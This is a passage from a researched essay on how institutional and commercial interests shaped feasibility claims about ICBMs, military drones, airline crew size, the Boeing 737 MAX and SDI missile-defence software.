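Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge sat on the Tea Pot Committee. They had recently left Hughes Aircraft, where they had helped develop an air-to-air missile, and founded their own company, Ramo-Wooldridge. The Air Force hired the company to support the committee's work. Gardner had considered RAND and two universities for that job but thought them too close to the Air Force. He later recalled choosing the other members hoping they would influence officers and officials who doubted the ICBM.

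After the committee recommended a new management body, the Air Force created the Western Development Division and gave Ramo-Wooldridge the contract for technical direction of the missile programme. According to the National Park Service, the company had 170 staff on the project at the beginning of 1954 and 5,182 by the end of 1960. So Ramo and Wooldridge, two of the people who had judged the missile feasible, went on to earn a great deal from that judgement.

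The Air Force at least partly recognised the problem. It barred Ramo-Wooldridge from developing or producing ICBM components without a senior official's permission, and kept the ban when the company merged with the parts maker Thompson Products in 1958. Charges of a conflict of interest continued, many from aircraft companies, which wanted the management work for themselves. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the new division, wrote in 1955 that these companies were trying to escape strong Air Force control and eliminate a competitor.

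The committee's forecast still proved about right, or slightly cautious if anything. The Air Force had three Atlas missiles ready for emergency use in September 1959, about five and a half years after the report. The members had also resisted their chairman, von Neumann, on one point. His strong views about the Soviet danger shaped the first draft, but the others insisted on stating that the intelligence was too thin to show how far Soviet missiles had progressed, and he had to put his "grave concern" in a personal statement.

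### How White overrode LeMay

Some senior officers had already questioned the Air Force's position on missiles. Early in 1953 General Earle Partridge, who led the command responsible for research and development, objected to an official letter saying that missiles were not revolutionary weapons. He predicted a split between a "small but vigorous" group that believed in missiles and "the old fogies" who would stick to aircraft. General Thomas White began a long reply, tore it up and told Partridge that he had "some very cogent points".

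White became vice chief of staff that June. On 14 May 1954, over LeMay's objections, he gave Atlas the highest development priority in the Air Force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, LeMay responded by manoeuvring Power into Partridge's old command to keep it away from missile enthusiasts. White countered with the Western Development Division, which was formally part of Power's command but had separate funding. When White became chief of staff in 1957, he made LeMay his vice chief. That September White warned his commanders against a "battleship attitude", and he later sent back a list of proposed promotions to brigadier general because it had too many bomber pilots.

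White had spent much of his early career as a military attaché in China, the Soviet Union, Italy and Brazil, and had flown little. He knew the service well but owed less of his standing to flying than LeMay did, which makes him close to the kind of witness one would choose based on Lahsen's study of climate modellers. He recalled often telling his staff that the country needed the missile build-up, even though it would hurt the Air Force they had grown up in.

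Missiles threatened the pilot's role within the Air Force, but the Air Force as an institution had a reason to want them, because losing them would have threatened its own role within the armed forces. Gainor notes that its top commanders endorsed Gardner's plan for Atlas in March 1954 partly because they feared losing ICBMs to the Army.

### Pilots or physics?

The political scientist Edmund Beard argued in *Developing the ICBM* (1976) that the United States could have built the intercontinental ballistic missile "considerably earlier". He blamed the delay on an Air Force whose structure and beliefs favoured bombers. He called the weight of atomic warheads a "false issue", because lighter ones had looked feasible since 1948. When light hydrogen bombs arrived, he wrote, the Air Staff, the service's headquarters planners, just fell back on other arguments.

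Gainor's study, a doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, is largely a reply to Beard. Gainor attributes the ICBM's delay to heavy, weak warheads and unsolved engineering problems. The design behind the hydrogen bomb dates only from early 1951, and until 1952 nobody knew how to stop a warhead from burning up as it fell back through the atmosphere. H. Julian Allen, a government engineer, then found that a blunt nose creates a shock wave that carries away much of the heat a sharp nose would absorb. Gainor also notes that Schriever told Congress in 1956 that light hydrogen bombs made the ICBM practical. Schriever said this before the Soviet satellite Sputnik gave everyone in the Air Force a reason to explain away the delay.

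The two explanations lead to different expectations, and some of these can be checked.

| Comparison | If attachment to bombers caused the delay | If technical limits caused it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no cockpit to defend | They want ICBMs much sooner | They hesitate too | President Truman's missile director, an industrialist, put anti-aircraft missiles first. RAND preferred winged missiles until about 1950 |
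| The Soviet Union, where the artillery ran ballistic missiles | It starts well ahead | It starts at about the same time | It approved an ICBM in 1954, as the United States did |
| Officers' views once light hydrogen bombs were in prospect | They find new objections | They drop their objections | The Air Force approved Atlas within about 16 months of the first hydrogen bomb test. LeMay resisted until 1958 |

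The Soviet comparison is mixed, because a heavy warhead made an ICBM a poor weapon but not an impossible one. Soviet leaders approved their missile, the R-7, without knowing that light hydrogen bombs were possible, and their engineers built a rocket of about 280 tons to carry a heavy warhead. It flew successfully in August 1957, about four months before Atlas did, but the Soviet Union only ever had a few R-7s ready for use.

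Gainor has the better case for the years before 1951, since people with no stake in bombers judged missiles much as the pilots did. LeMay's later resistance fits Beard's case better. When Schriever told him that Atlas could carry one megaton, about seventy times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, LeMay told him to come back when it could carry something bigger than a firecracker. Warhead power had been a real objection in 1951, but the Tea Pot Committee had answered it by the time LeMay said this. Even so, he gave up his opposition when work began on Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that met one of his conditions, instant launch. Atlas did not meet it, because crews first had to load the missile with liquid oxygen.

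The years from 1951 to 1953 are the hardest to judge. RAND had reported in December 1950 that long-range missiles were feasible, and some Air Force officers dismissed this as "highly theoretical". The Air Staff then resisted calls to speed up Atlas, and in 1953 it settled on a plan for a working missile by 1965. Gainor accepts that the Air Staff resisted but attributes this partly to a belief that Atlas needed another decade. That belief could have come from an honest estimate, a preference for bombers, or both.

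The working papers behind the 1,500-foot requirement might help answer this question by showing whether somebody calculated the figure from the bomb's power and a list of targets or simply chose it. Snark, a winged missile that looked like a fighter, received far more money. If the officers who demanded 1,500 feet let Snark miss by more with a similar warhead, that would be strong evidence for Beard. The same would be true of a record showing that bomber pilots changed their minds about missiles later than other officers who had read the same reports.

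### Who may fly a drone

The Air Force faced the same suspicion over drones half a century later. Robert Gates recalls in his memoir that in 1992, when he ran the CIA, the Air Force declined to develop drones with him. He was told that people joined the Air Force to fly aeroplanes, and drones had no pilot. He found the same attitude when he became Secretary of Defense in 2006. Grant (2020), in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, compares this account with budget records, official reports and interviews with officers.

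In mid-2007 the Air Force was running eight Predator patrols, each with about 80 people. The Predator is a slow, propeller-driven drone that can watch an area for more than a day. Gates pressed for 18 patrols within a year and later for 60, and offered $2 billion to help pay for them. He visited bases in Nevada, Iraq and Afghanistan and became convinced that the Air Force had capacity it wasn't using. Gates had a stake of his own, because he was responsible for two wars in which commanders wanted more surveillance. The Air Force also had to prepare for enemies who could shoot a Predator down.

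Careers are a more direct sign of what an organisation values. For *Dark Horizon*, Byrnes (2015) surveyed 114 drone pilots and sensor operators and examined personnel records. In one round of promotions to major in 2014, the Air Force chose 24.1% of the fighter pilots and 7.5% of the drone pilots for full-time military schooling, a step towards senior command. The drone figure excludes an F-15 pilot who was about to return to fighters. Crews who launched drones from bases under rocket fire logged their flying hours as "combat support", while the crews of manned aircraft overhead received full combat credit.

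Byrnes, an Air Force captain, had no comparison group for the survey, and some of the answers were angry. The records also allow a less hostile explanation. More than 570 junior officers served at one drone base in Nevada, so only a few could hold the leadership posts that promotion boards look for. In the drone force's early years, commanders also often sent it their least competitive officers.

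Byrnes also cites a survey by Jeffrey Smith whose results are harder to explain without self-interest. Fighter pilots were the only group of officers who thought that fighter pilots made the best senior leaders and that drones should come last in the budget. They also expected most future wars to be irregular, such as wars against insurgents, yet they opposed shifting money to prepare for them. They might have had good reasons, such as a belief that a rarer war against a major power would do more damage. But when one group's answer differs from everyone else's and also protects that group's role, it is reasonable to ask for those reasons.

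Fighter pilots also built up the drone force. General Ronald Fogleman, chief of staff in the mid-1990s, persuaded the Pentagon to transfer the Predator from the Army to the Air Force, which formed its first Predator squadron in 1995. General John Jumper, another career fighter pilot, had the aircraft improved and backed the plan to arm it with Hellfire missiles. This is good evidence that pilots did not simply reject drones, but weaker evidence that their stake in their own role didn't matter, because the transfer took a promising aircraft away from a rival service. Grant, an Air Force lieutenant colonel with twenty years as an aviator, interviewed Fogleman among others and concludes that pilot culture affected how fast and how well the service adopted drones more than whether it adopted them.

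Some of the objections to the Predator were plainly technical. Its engine was weak and loud, it couldn't climb above much of the bad weather, and it needed de-icing equipment. Satellite links could carry data for only a limited number of drones at once. Fighter pilots over Afghanistan and Iraq also complained from experience about having to fly around the zones set aside for Predators, which delayed them on the way to urgent targets.

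The dispute about who should fly drones is closer to a feasibility claim. The Air Force insisted on fully qualified pilots, all of them officers, because drone crews had to apply the rules for using lethal force and fly in regulated airspace. The Army let warrant officers and enlisted soldiers fly its drones. In 2005 the Federal Aviation Administration began to require a visible registration number on drones heavier than 55 pounds. Grant thinks this strengthened the Air Force's position, but a registration requirement is weak support for a rule about who may fly. Fogleman argued more convincingly that aircraft failed at unacceptable rates when the Army treated them like trucks in a motor pool.

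Both services flew versions of the same aircraft, so a researcher could compare their accident rates and their errors in using weapons, adjusting for their different missions. That comparison would be better evidence than Fogleman's remark. The Air Force itself later let enlisted personnel fly some drones, which suggests that flying them never technically required an officer.

### A machine that could land on a carrier

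Landing on an aircraft carrier is among the hardest things pilots do, and the US Navy grades every attempt. Markus Gudmundsson, a Navy captain, told Grant that these grades become part of a naval aviator's identity, and that a drone able to land by itself would threaten that identity.

In July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental jet built by Northrop Grumman for the Navy, landed on the USS George H.W. Bush with no pilot aboard or flying it remotely. On a later flight it detected a navigation fault and diverted to an airfield ashore. In 2014 it flew in the carrier's landing pattern alongside crewed aircraft and kept to the Navy's standard of one launch or landing every 90 seconds. In April 2015 it refuelled in the air. *Winged Luddites* (Spataro, Phillips-Levine and Tenbusch, 2022) reports that it touched down so precisely that repeated landings on the same spot dented the armoured deck.

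The Navy put both X-47Bs into storage in July 2015, after spending more than $1.4 billion. It had planned a successor for surveillance and attack, but officials, officers and members of Congress couldn't agree on whether that aircraft should be able to fight its way through strong air defences. In the 2017 budget they replaced it with a tanker drone, now called the MQ-25 Stingray, which extends the range of crewed fighters.

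Edward McCabe, a Navy captain who had flown patrol aircraft, told Grant that naval aviators fought the X-47B and its successor until the programs ended. Michael Wallace, who had commanded a carrier's air wing, disagreed. He said aviators found the technology exciting, but nobody had shown them a task they needed it for. He recalled that aviators flying over Iraq and Afghanistan had welcomed video sent to their cockpits from Air Force drones. Carriers also have little room for another type of aircraft with its own spare parts and mechanics, and the Navy's drone competed for money with the crewed fighters the Navy was already buying.

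By 2015, tests of the X-47B had largely shown that an aircraft could operate from a carrier without a pilot. The remaining disputes were over whether the Navy should want one and what it would give up to pay for it. Technical tests can't answer those questions, which leaves more room for people's interest in keeping their own roles to influence the outcome.

### Does a drone need a fighter pilot nearby?

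Since then the argument has moved from replacing the fighter pilot to supervising drones. In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, and both companies' prototypes flew in 2025. The usual technical reason for keeping a crewed fighter close is that if an enemy jams the link to a distant control station, someone nearby can still direct the drones.

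Spataro and colleagues noticed that this answer suits fighter pilots well, because if every drone needs a crewed fighter beside it, drones can never replace crewed fighters. They cite studies in which groups of autonomous drones stayed effective after losing up to 90% of their communications, and in which direct human intervention made them fight worse. They also cite a program that beat a human pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, although a simulator removes many of the difficulties of real combat.

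Two of the three were naval aviators on the F/A-18 fighter, so the argument went against their own interest. Spataro had commanded a drone squadron and stood to gain more from it. All three still wanted human oversight, with people setting the drones' aims, monitoring them and able to shut them off. They objected to the claim that those people must sit in a new fighter, when an existing fighter or an E-2 Hawkeye, the Navy's radar aircraft, might do.

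That claim could be tested directly. The same drones could fly the same missions under the same jamming, with supervisors in a fighter, in a Hawkeye and on the ground, and observers could count how often each group stopped a wrong attack in time. The result would be more convincing if people from outside the fighter community chose the missions, because graduates of the Navy's elite fighter and test-pilot schools have a large part in deciding how the Navy evaluates new aircraft. In the air wing where Spataro and colleagues served, these graduates held nearly 52% of the leading posts, though they make up about 20% of all naval aviators.

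## How did jobs and sales shape claims about what airline pilots are needed for?

The longest-running dispute about civil cockpit crews is over how large they should be. Unions gain from larger crews, while airlines and the manufacturers that supply them gain from smaller ones. The two sides have argued about safety for most of a century, and in 1981 a US government inquiry checked both sides' evidence.

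### The third seat

Many large airliners of the mid-twentieth century carried a third person in the cockpit, usually a flight engineer who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the argument over this third position. At hearings in 1947, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, joined the flight engineers in asking for a third crew member on four-engine aircraft. The manufacturers were opposed, except for Lockheed, which had designed its Constellation for a crew of three. The only airlines in favour were Eastern and TWA, which had both committed to the Constellation.

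From 1948, US regulators required a flight engineer on any airliner certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced this weight rule with an assessment of the crew's workload. It approved the DC-9 for a crew of two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

The 737 then flew with a cockpit crew of two at some airlines and three at others. Arbitrators gave United's pilots a third crew member in 1970, for the length of one labour contract, and other airlines followed. A year later another arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to fly with two, because Hawaii had light traffic and good weather. Frontier's pilots agreed to drop the third crew member in a 1976 contract. When Wien, an Alaskan airline, cut its crews to two in 1977, its pilots went on strike and did not accept the change until 1979. Local flying conditions may explain the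 Aloha decision, but at Frontier and Wien the crew shrank through bargaining, with no change in the aircraft.

Pilots and flight engineers also fought each other over who should occupy the third cockpit seat. A federal board awarded it to the pilots at one airline in 1961, which set off labour disputes at others. A union that cared only about having a third person in the cockpit would have had less reason to mind which group that person came from, although pilots could argue that a third pilot was more useful in an emergency.

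### How the 1981 inquiry worked

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a longer version of the DC-9, for two pilots. ALPA objected strongly. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, an agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981, and a task force was then appointed. President Reagan gave it 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the jets then in development, including the Boeing 757 and 767.

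None of its three members worked for an airline, an aircraft manufacturer or a union. John McLucas, the chairman, ran a satellite communications business. Fred Drinkwater headed aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf was Inspector General of the Air Force. But McLucas had run the FAA, whose decision was under review.

The members borrowed most of their experts from NASA and the Air Force, looking for people who "had no ax to grind". They held ten days of public hearings and used the last three to let each side answer the other. They also visited manufacturers in the United States and Europe and rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights.

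ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that two pilots could be overloaded at the worst moments. They said automated systems failed more often than manufacturers claimed, and that a third person could watch for other aircraft or help if a pilot collapsed. Manufacturers and airlines answered that automation had removed so much work that a third person would get bored and distract the others. Some claimed that two people were safer than three.

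These positions mostly matched the interests of the people who held them, but ALPA conceded that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary. The Allied Pilots Association, which represented American Airlines crews, took a position between the two camps. It said the question was whether two people could do the job as well as a larger crew, which can be tested with evidence.

### Each side's accident figures

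McLucas and colleagues show how much each side's statistics depended on which accidents it counted. Boeing compared jets worldwide and found that two-person crews had the better safety record. ALPA objected that the three-person group included wide-body jets, which had more accidents. The objection had some merit, but ALPA then added propeller-driven airliners with a poor record to the two-person group, which made three-person crews look safer.

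The FAA's study left out accidents that the crew couldn't have influenced, and it also found a lower accident rate for crews of two than for crews of three. The Task Force applied the same criteria more consistently and removed another 50 accidents. The rate for two-person crews was then slightly higher than the rate for three-person crews, but the difference was not statistically significant.

United and ALPA had run a trial on the 737 in which the third crew member spotted other aircraft sooner and more often than either pilot did. The Task Force gave the result little weight because everyone in those cockpits "had a vested interest in the outcome of the test". Pilots who wanted to keep the third crew member could have skewed the result by looking out of the window a little less.

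The Task Force then compiled its own list of 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| US passenger jets, 1971–1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
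| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of it. For crew-related accidents, crews of two look slightly better per departure but worse per hour, because their flights were only about half as long. The Task Force preferred to count departures because most accidents happen near airports. That is a sensible reason, but a union statistician could have chosen hours in good faith.

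Some of the evidence favoured the unions. Two-person crews probably sent a confidential NASA system more reports of straying from their assigned altitude. But three-person crews reported more near-collisions per departure, and both kinds of report were voluntary. In the near-collisions that three-person crews noticed in time to react, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. That is close to the one-third expected if all three were equally watchful, and it doesn't show how often a crew of two would have seen the danger too late.

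The three members unanimously found that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. They thought the same would probably be true of the new Boeing jets and the Airbus A310, once those planes had passed their certification tests.

The weakest step in the Task Force's argument was to conclude that crews of two were "at least as safe" because the two safety records were "statistically indistinguishable". Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. But two-person jets had by then made more than 19 million departures in over 14 years, so a large difference was unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The unions had asked the FAA to test each new aircraft with both crew sizes. The Task Force rejected this because differences in training, procedures and personality would hide any effect of crew size in an experiment of practical length.

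### Money and habit

The Task Force thought it was as mistaken to say that the unions cared only about jobs as to say that the manufacturers cared only about profit. It reasoned that each side would suffer if it pursued its own goal at the expense of the other, since unnecessary wages could bankrupt the airlines that employed the pilots, and crashes would frighten away the passengers who paid for the aircraft. Airline and manufacturing executives also flew on these aircraft with their families.

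This is a good argument that nobody was knowingly trading lives for money. It is a weaker argument against unintentional bias, which persisted among the bargainers in the mock lawsuit even when they were rewarded for accuracy. The incentives were also uneven, since a third cockpit seat protected particular jobs immediately, while an airline's bankruptcy was a remote risk that everyone shared. The Task Force recalculated each side's figures regardless of what it believed about their motives, which was sounder than its theory.

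It also found that pilots who usually flew in crews of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those who usually flew in crews of two tended to see no difference. If pay and jobs had been the only influence, pilots in crews of two should also have wanted a third person, since that would have created jobs for their union's members.

Habit and self-interest are hard to separate, though. A pilot used to a crew of three also worked with people whose jobs were at risk, and may have started out in the third seat. It would have been useful to look at pilots who had moved from one kind of crew to the other without changing employers. If they changed their minds after a year or so, familiarity would be the better explanation. The Task Force recorded the pattern from conversations and didn't measure it, so we don't know which influence was stronger. Either way, the confidence of experienced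 pilots was weaker evidence than it seemed, because most had long experience with only one kind of crew.

### One pilot awake

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) now argues for keeping two pilots in the cockpit. Airbus and Dassault have both pursued letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which would have to approve this arrangement, calls it "extended minimum-crew operations". It differs from single-pilot operations, in which only one pilot is on board.

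Airlines now put extra pilots on very long flights so that the crew can rest in turns. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, say the new arrangement is meant to reduce the number of pilots that long-haul flights need. But they do not expect it to save money while the legal limits on pilots' duty hours stay the same. Much of the commercial value therefore depends on a second change in the law, and they found no sign that regulators were planning one.

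The unions have responded with a campaign called Safety Starts with 2, led by ALPA and the international federation of pilots' associations. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) brought cabin crew, air traffic controllers and ground staff into the campaign, announcing the move in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. Sara Nelson, who chairs its aviation section, called the manufacturers' plans "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". The federation is open that its members' jobs are at stake. Its campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, warns of "automation-driven de-staffing across aviation" and predicts that cuts will reach the cabin, the ramp and the control tower next.

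ALPA's record is some reason to treat its claims with caution. In 1981 it argued that two pilots were too few, and it now praises the safety of a system built around two. Both times it defended the crew size that protected existing jobs. But going from two people to one differs from going from three to two, because when the third crew member left, each remaining pilot still had a colleague who could check a decision or take over the controls.

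American accident data from the 1980s show how valuable a second pilot can be. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites 51 cases in which a pilot on a scheduled airline flight became incapacitated. The other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Over the same years, 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. These figures probably overstate the danger of the manufacturers' proposal, because charter aircraft of that era had much less automation than a modern airliner and because a sleeping second pilot is still safer than none.

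### What the European study found

EASA commissioned an outside study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and several partners. The European Union paid for the study, which had a budget of €930,000 according to EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*. The researchers consulted Airbus, Dassault and Embraer as well as the pilots' associations.

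They first described how two pilots handle some two dozen situations, such as an engine failure or a sick passenger, and then asked what would change if one of them were asleep. They reviewed published research, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots across Europe and ran two experiments in flight simulators. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined tiredness, boredom and waking up. In the other, a lone pilot dealt with faults and emergencies in an A350 simulator.

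In the A320 experiment, pilots flying alone rated their workload in ordinary flight as comfortable or lower, and crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest as without one. The engine fire result is limited because the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

Pilots found it harder to stay alert. In 80% of the crews, they reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The sleeping pilot is also slow to help, because sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can impair judgement for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before losing the ability to act.

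Lone pilots also have no one to catch their mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency, one chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the error only after the second pilot returned. Cameras and eye trackers might detect a pilot who has collapsed, but Rutten and colleagues judged existing devices less reliable than a human colleague. In an older simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Healthy pilots also need a toilet roughly every two hours, and the solo periods under discussion last two hours or more.

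The researchers concluded in June 2025 that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA adopted nearly the same words, adding that the conclusion applied to present cockpit designs and "within the limits of the research". *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), a commentary in a medical journal, reached a similar view of the devices for detecting incapacitation. ALPA, a pilots' union, reprinted the commentary. The union naturally chooses articles that help its case, but the journal had published this one first.

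### Why "not demonstrated" is weaker than "impossible"

The NLR study examined whether the available evidence established that cruising with one pilot is as safe as cruising with two. It did not try to show that solo cruising is impossible, which would mean showing that no cockpit, procedure or training could make it as safe. For several of the manufacturers' planned systems, there was hardly any evidence to examine. Rutten and colleagues repeatedly note that the manufacturers had given no details of these systems, so nobody could estimate how well they would work.

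The manufacturers may have been silent because their designs were unfinished or commercially secret, or because their test results were disappointing. An outsider can't tell which. The manufacturers stood to gain from a favourable finding, so their silence is slight evidence that they had nothing decisive to show, but we can infer little from it about what they could build in ten years.

The obstacles also differ in kind. Better sensors could detect a collapsed pilot. Sleep inertia is biological, so engineers would have to work around it, for instance with an aircraft that can fly safely without pilot input for half an hour. Cross-checking is harder still to replace, because software can check predictable tasks but the researchers found no substitute for a colleague who questions an unusual decision.

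Equal safety is also very difficult to prove in advance. In the 1970s, American airlines had at most about one fatal accident per million departures. To show with 95% confidence that a new way of flying meets that standard, an airline would need about three million flights without a fatal accident, and no simulator programme comes close to that number. The 1981 Task Force could rely on millions of flights because two-person jets had been in service since the 1960s. Airlines have no such record for solo cruising and can't build one without permission to start.

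The burden of proof therefore fell on different sides in the two inquiries. In 1981, inconclusive accident data helped the side that wanted smaller crews, but in 2025 inconclusive research hurt it. The difference in experience justifies this, but it also makes the 2025 finding weaker evidence about the idea's merits than its critics may suppose. EASA's solution is to introduce the new technology while two pilots are still at the controls. It says a "Smart Cockpit", which would monitor the pilots and lighten their work, might later support other arrangements if it proves its worth in normal flights.

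Reactions differed partly over how to describe the result. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, thought the idea had stalled for now. Dubois, in Aviation Week's *Daily Memo* column, thought EASA had changed its mind, but the agency called the result "aligned with expectations". AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) supports the agency, since EASA had already written in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change first.

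EASA had its own reasons to be careful. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, calls the subject "very sensitive" and reports that EASA asked the researchers to stop promoting their website and drop plans for a LinkedIn account. EASA also decided against appearances at public events. The limited publicity spared the regulator some criticism during the project. There is no sign that it softened the conclusions, which went against the manufacturers and which EASA published in full.

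Meanwhile, the US has tightened a rule for much smaller aircraft. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, a change that affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

### Four seconds in the 737 MAX

A manufacturer that wants fewer pilots has to argue that the aircraft can do without them. With the 737 MAX, Boeing instead had a reason to rely on pilots to correct a fault quickly.

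The MAX was a more fuel-efficient version of the 737, a jet first certified in 1967. Boeing promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it after a short computer course, without simulator training. Simulator sessions are expensive and take pilots away from their normal flights. In a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing agreed to cut the price by $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Boeing therefore had a direct financial interest in the claim that existing 737 pilots already knew how to handle the MAX.

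The aircraft's larger engines changed how it behaved when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down even when it wasn't high, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

Boeing's safety assessment treated such a fault as manageable because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it within about four seconds. In 2012, however, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and rated the result catastrophic.

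When a slow response means a crash, almost every crew must be fast enough, so the average matters little. The single slow response in the test doesn't show how the average pilot would do, but it was a good reason to test more pilots, including ordinary airline crews who didn't know what was coming. Boeing instead kept the four-second assumption and did not tell the FAA about the test.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the pilots tried to counter it but could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people in total, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic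 staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The staff blamed Boeing's management and technical assumptions, including its assumptions about pilots' reaction times, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

The FAA had delegated some of that oversight to Boeing employees, who checked compliance on its behalf. Some of them knew about the ten-second test and didn't tell the FAA. They had an obvious conflict of interest, although the rules didn't clearly require them to report such a result.

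Boeing says it followed the established process, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification complied with the regulations. Boeing also argued that pilots did not need to know about MCAS to stop it, because the fault resembled a runaway stabiliser, in which the tail moves without a command. Pilots already trained for that emergency, and the remedy was to switch off the motor that moves the tail.

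The flight before the Lion Air crash lends this some support. A different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely, but only after MCAS had pushed the nose down several times and with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help. One flight is too little evidence to renew the case for a third crew member, and it doesn't support assuming that two pilots will respond within four seconds.

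The NTSB also found that when Boeing tested how pilots would respond, it simulated the movement of the tail without the other effects of a failed sensor. The crews who died also faced a shaking control column and conflicting warnings about speed and altitude, and had to work out which problem to deal with first. A test with only one symptom measures how fast a pilot can carry out a known remedy, but these crews first had to find out what was wrong.

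Federal guidance used the four-second figure before the MAX to judge how quickly pilots would respond to such faults, so a manufacturer with no sales to protect might well have used it too. Commercial interest therefore doesn't explain well where the assumption came from. It better explains why Boeing kept the assumption after the 2012 test and resisted anything that would have drawn attention to MCAS. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. The software was later left out of the pilots' manuals.

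It is less clear whether individuals deceived the regulator or only persuaded themselves. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only one who stood trial. In January 2020, while the MAX was grounded worldwide, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

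## Who judged whether computers could run a missile defence, and what did they stand to gain?

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), depended on software, because computers would have to run a battle too fast for people to direct. Nobody could rehearse that battle realistically beforehand. Whether anyone could trust such software was a technical question, but several of the people who answered it in the 1980s worked for the programme, stood to receive research money from it or had political reasons to oppose it. The same question has arisen again with Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is now developing.

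### What the software had to do

The Eastport Study Group, an advisory panel appointed by the programme, set out the timetable of an attack in its *Summer Study 1985* (1985). A missile is easiest to find and destroy while its engines burn, which lasts only a few minutes. It then releases about ten warheads, possibly with decoys among them, on slightly different paths, and these coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last chance to stop them, as they fall through the atmosphere, may last only 40 seconds. According to Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, a guide to teaching the dispute to computing students, planners imagined tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys.

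The software would have to count the launches, tell warheads from decoys, predict their paths, assign weapons to them, check for hits and fire again at any that were left. A person would still decide whether to release the weapons, and the panel thought commanders might arm some groups of satellites and not others. After that, the satellites would pick their own targets without a person approving each shot. People could control such a system only if they knew before the battle that they could trust the software, because they couldn't correct it during the fighting.

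### Why Parnas resigned

David Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, had worked for the US Navy for more than a decade and helped develop software for its A-7 attack aircraft. He recalls in *SDI* (1988) that the programme invited him in May 1985 to join its panel on battle-management computing at $1,000 a day. He went to the first meeting and then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, spent two weeks writing papers on the problems he expected. He resigned on 28 June. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported that the panel had nine members and that Parnas enclosed 17 pages of memorandums with his resignation letter.

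He argued first that programmers have to know what their program will face. Here that depended on which decoys and tactics the Soviet Union chose, probably after studying the defence. The software could meet its specification and still fail if the specification described the wrong attack.

Testing wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a simulated attack contains only what its designers thought of, and the only fully realistic test would be a nuclear war. Large programs normally become reliable as people use them and fix the faults they find, but an attack lasting half an hour would leave no time for that. The defenders also couldn't delay the attack to fix a fault, the way NASA can postpone a shuttle launch when a computer malfunctions. Parnas concluded that nobody could justifiably expect the software to work the first time it was needed.

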